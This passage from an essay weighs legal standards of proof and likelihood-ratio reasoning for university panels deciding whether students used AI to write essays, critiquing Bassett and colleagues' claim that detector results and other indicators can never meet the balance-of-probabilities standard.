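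David Kaye (1979) focused on missing evidence. An event organiser who could have issued tickets or found witnesses, but offers only attendance figures, gives the court a reason to doubt his case. This explanation fits universities best. A panel can usually ask for drafts and question the student easily, so one that relies on the flag alone has failed to seek evidence that might have changed its decision. On this view, though, a flag could be enough if a proper search turned up nothing else.

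Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) defend the opposing view, that a standard of proof is a probability threshold. The best argument for it is that rejecting good statistics leads to more mistakes. In the 97.5% example, the detector flags 277 essays. Finding against all the students flagged would wrongly punish 7, while clearing them all would miss 270 who used AI. Even if a wrongful punishment is ten times as bad as a missed case, finding against them all does less harm, equivalent to 70 missed cases rather than 270.

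This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the 97.5% is reliable and that a university must punish either everyone or no one, when it could also investigate. Someone who thinks only probability matters can therefore still support talking to the student first, and would disagree with Kaye or Smith mainly about what to do if the investigation finds no new evidence.

Courts have often been reluctant to decide cases on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said that a bus had forced her car off the road. Only one company was licensed to run buses on that street, but a Massachusetts court held that this didn't prove the bus was the company's. In Australia, where Bassett and colleagues work, the High Court's 1938 *Briginshaw* ruling requires a judge to be actually persuaded of a fact, not to find it through "a mere mechanical comparison of probabilities independently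 of any belief in its reality". University panels aren't courts, but a panel that follows this approach would have to believe that the particular student cheated, and a high detection score wouldn't be enough on its own.

### Whether a combination of indicators can reach the standard

Bassett and colleagues make a much stronger claim than any of these theories. They list as evidence detector results, stylistic markers, resemblance to a chatbot's answer, a chatbot's claim to have written the text, changes from past work, silence, confessions under pressure and missing drafts. They say "any combination of evidence from this list" will fall short of the "more likely than not" standard.

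As a claim about probability, this is wrong. The evidence makes AI use more likely than not when:

combined likelihood ratio > (1 − base rate) / base rate

The combined likelihood ratio has to exceed 9 at a base rate of 10%, but only 2.3 at a base rate of 30%. The detector in Bassett and colleagues' example has a likelihood ratio of 90, so its flag alone is enough in both cases.

They would answer that nobody knows the base rate. That is a reason to doubt whether a panel can show that it has met the standard, but it doesn't justify the word "never", because the base rate might be high enough.

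A panel can meet the standard even without a detector. Suppose that students who used AI are three times as likely as other students to show a marked change in style, and four times as likely to have no drafts when the course required them. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of AI use by 12, which raises a base rate of 10% to a 57% chance. But an honest student who fell ill and wrote the essay in one night might show both signs. If the missing drafts therefore only double the odds once the panel knows about the change in style, the two signs multiply the odds by 6 and the chance is 40%.

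Bassett and colleagues also argue, correctly, that detection can never be definitive because a person could have written any text an AI produces. But the balance of probabilities doesn't require certainty. Courts rely on signatures, for example, even though someone could have forged them.

Their claim is more plausible if it means that combining general statistics never produces evidence about an individual. Even then, the list is too broad, because a comparison with the student's own earlier work is about that student. So is a confession, although pressure can make it worthless.

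For most of these indicators, nobody has measured how often they occur among honest students, so a panel that combines them is largely guessing how much weight each deserves. Several also overlap, such as a detector flag and stylistic markers. For each indicator, a panel should therefore explain why an honest student would be unlikely to show it and what it adds to the others.
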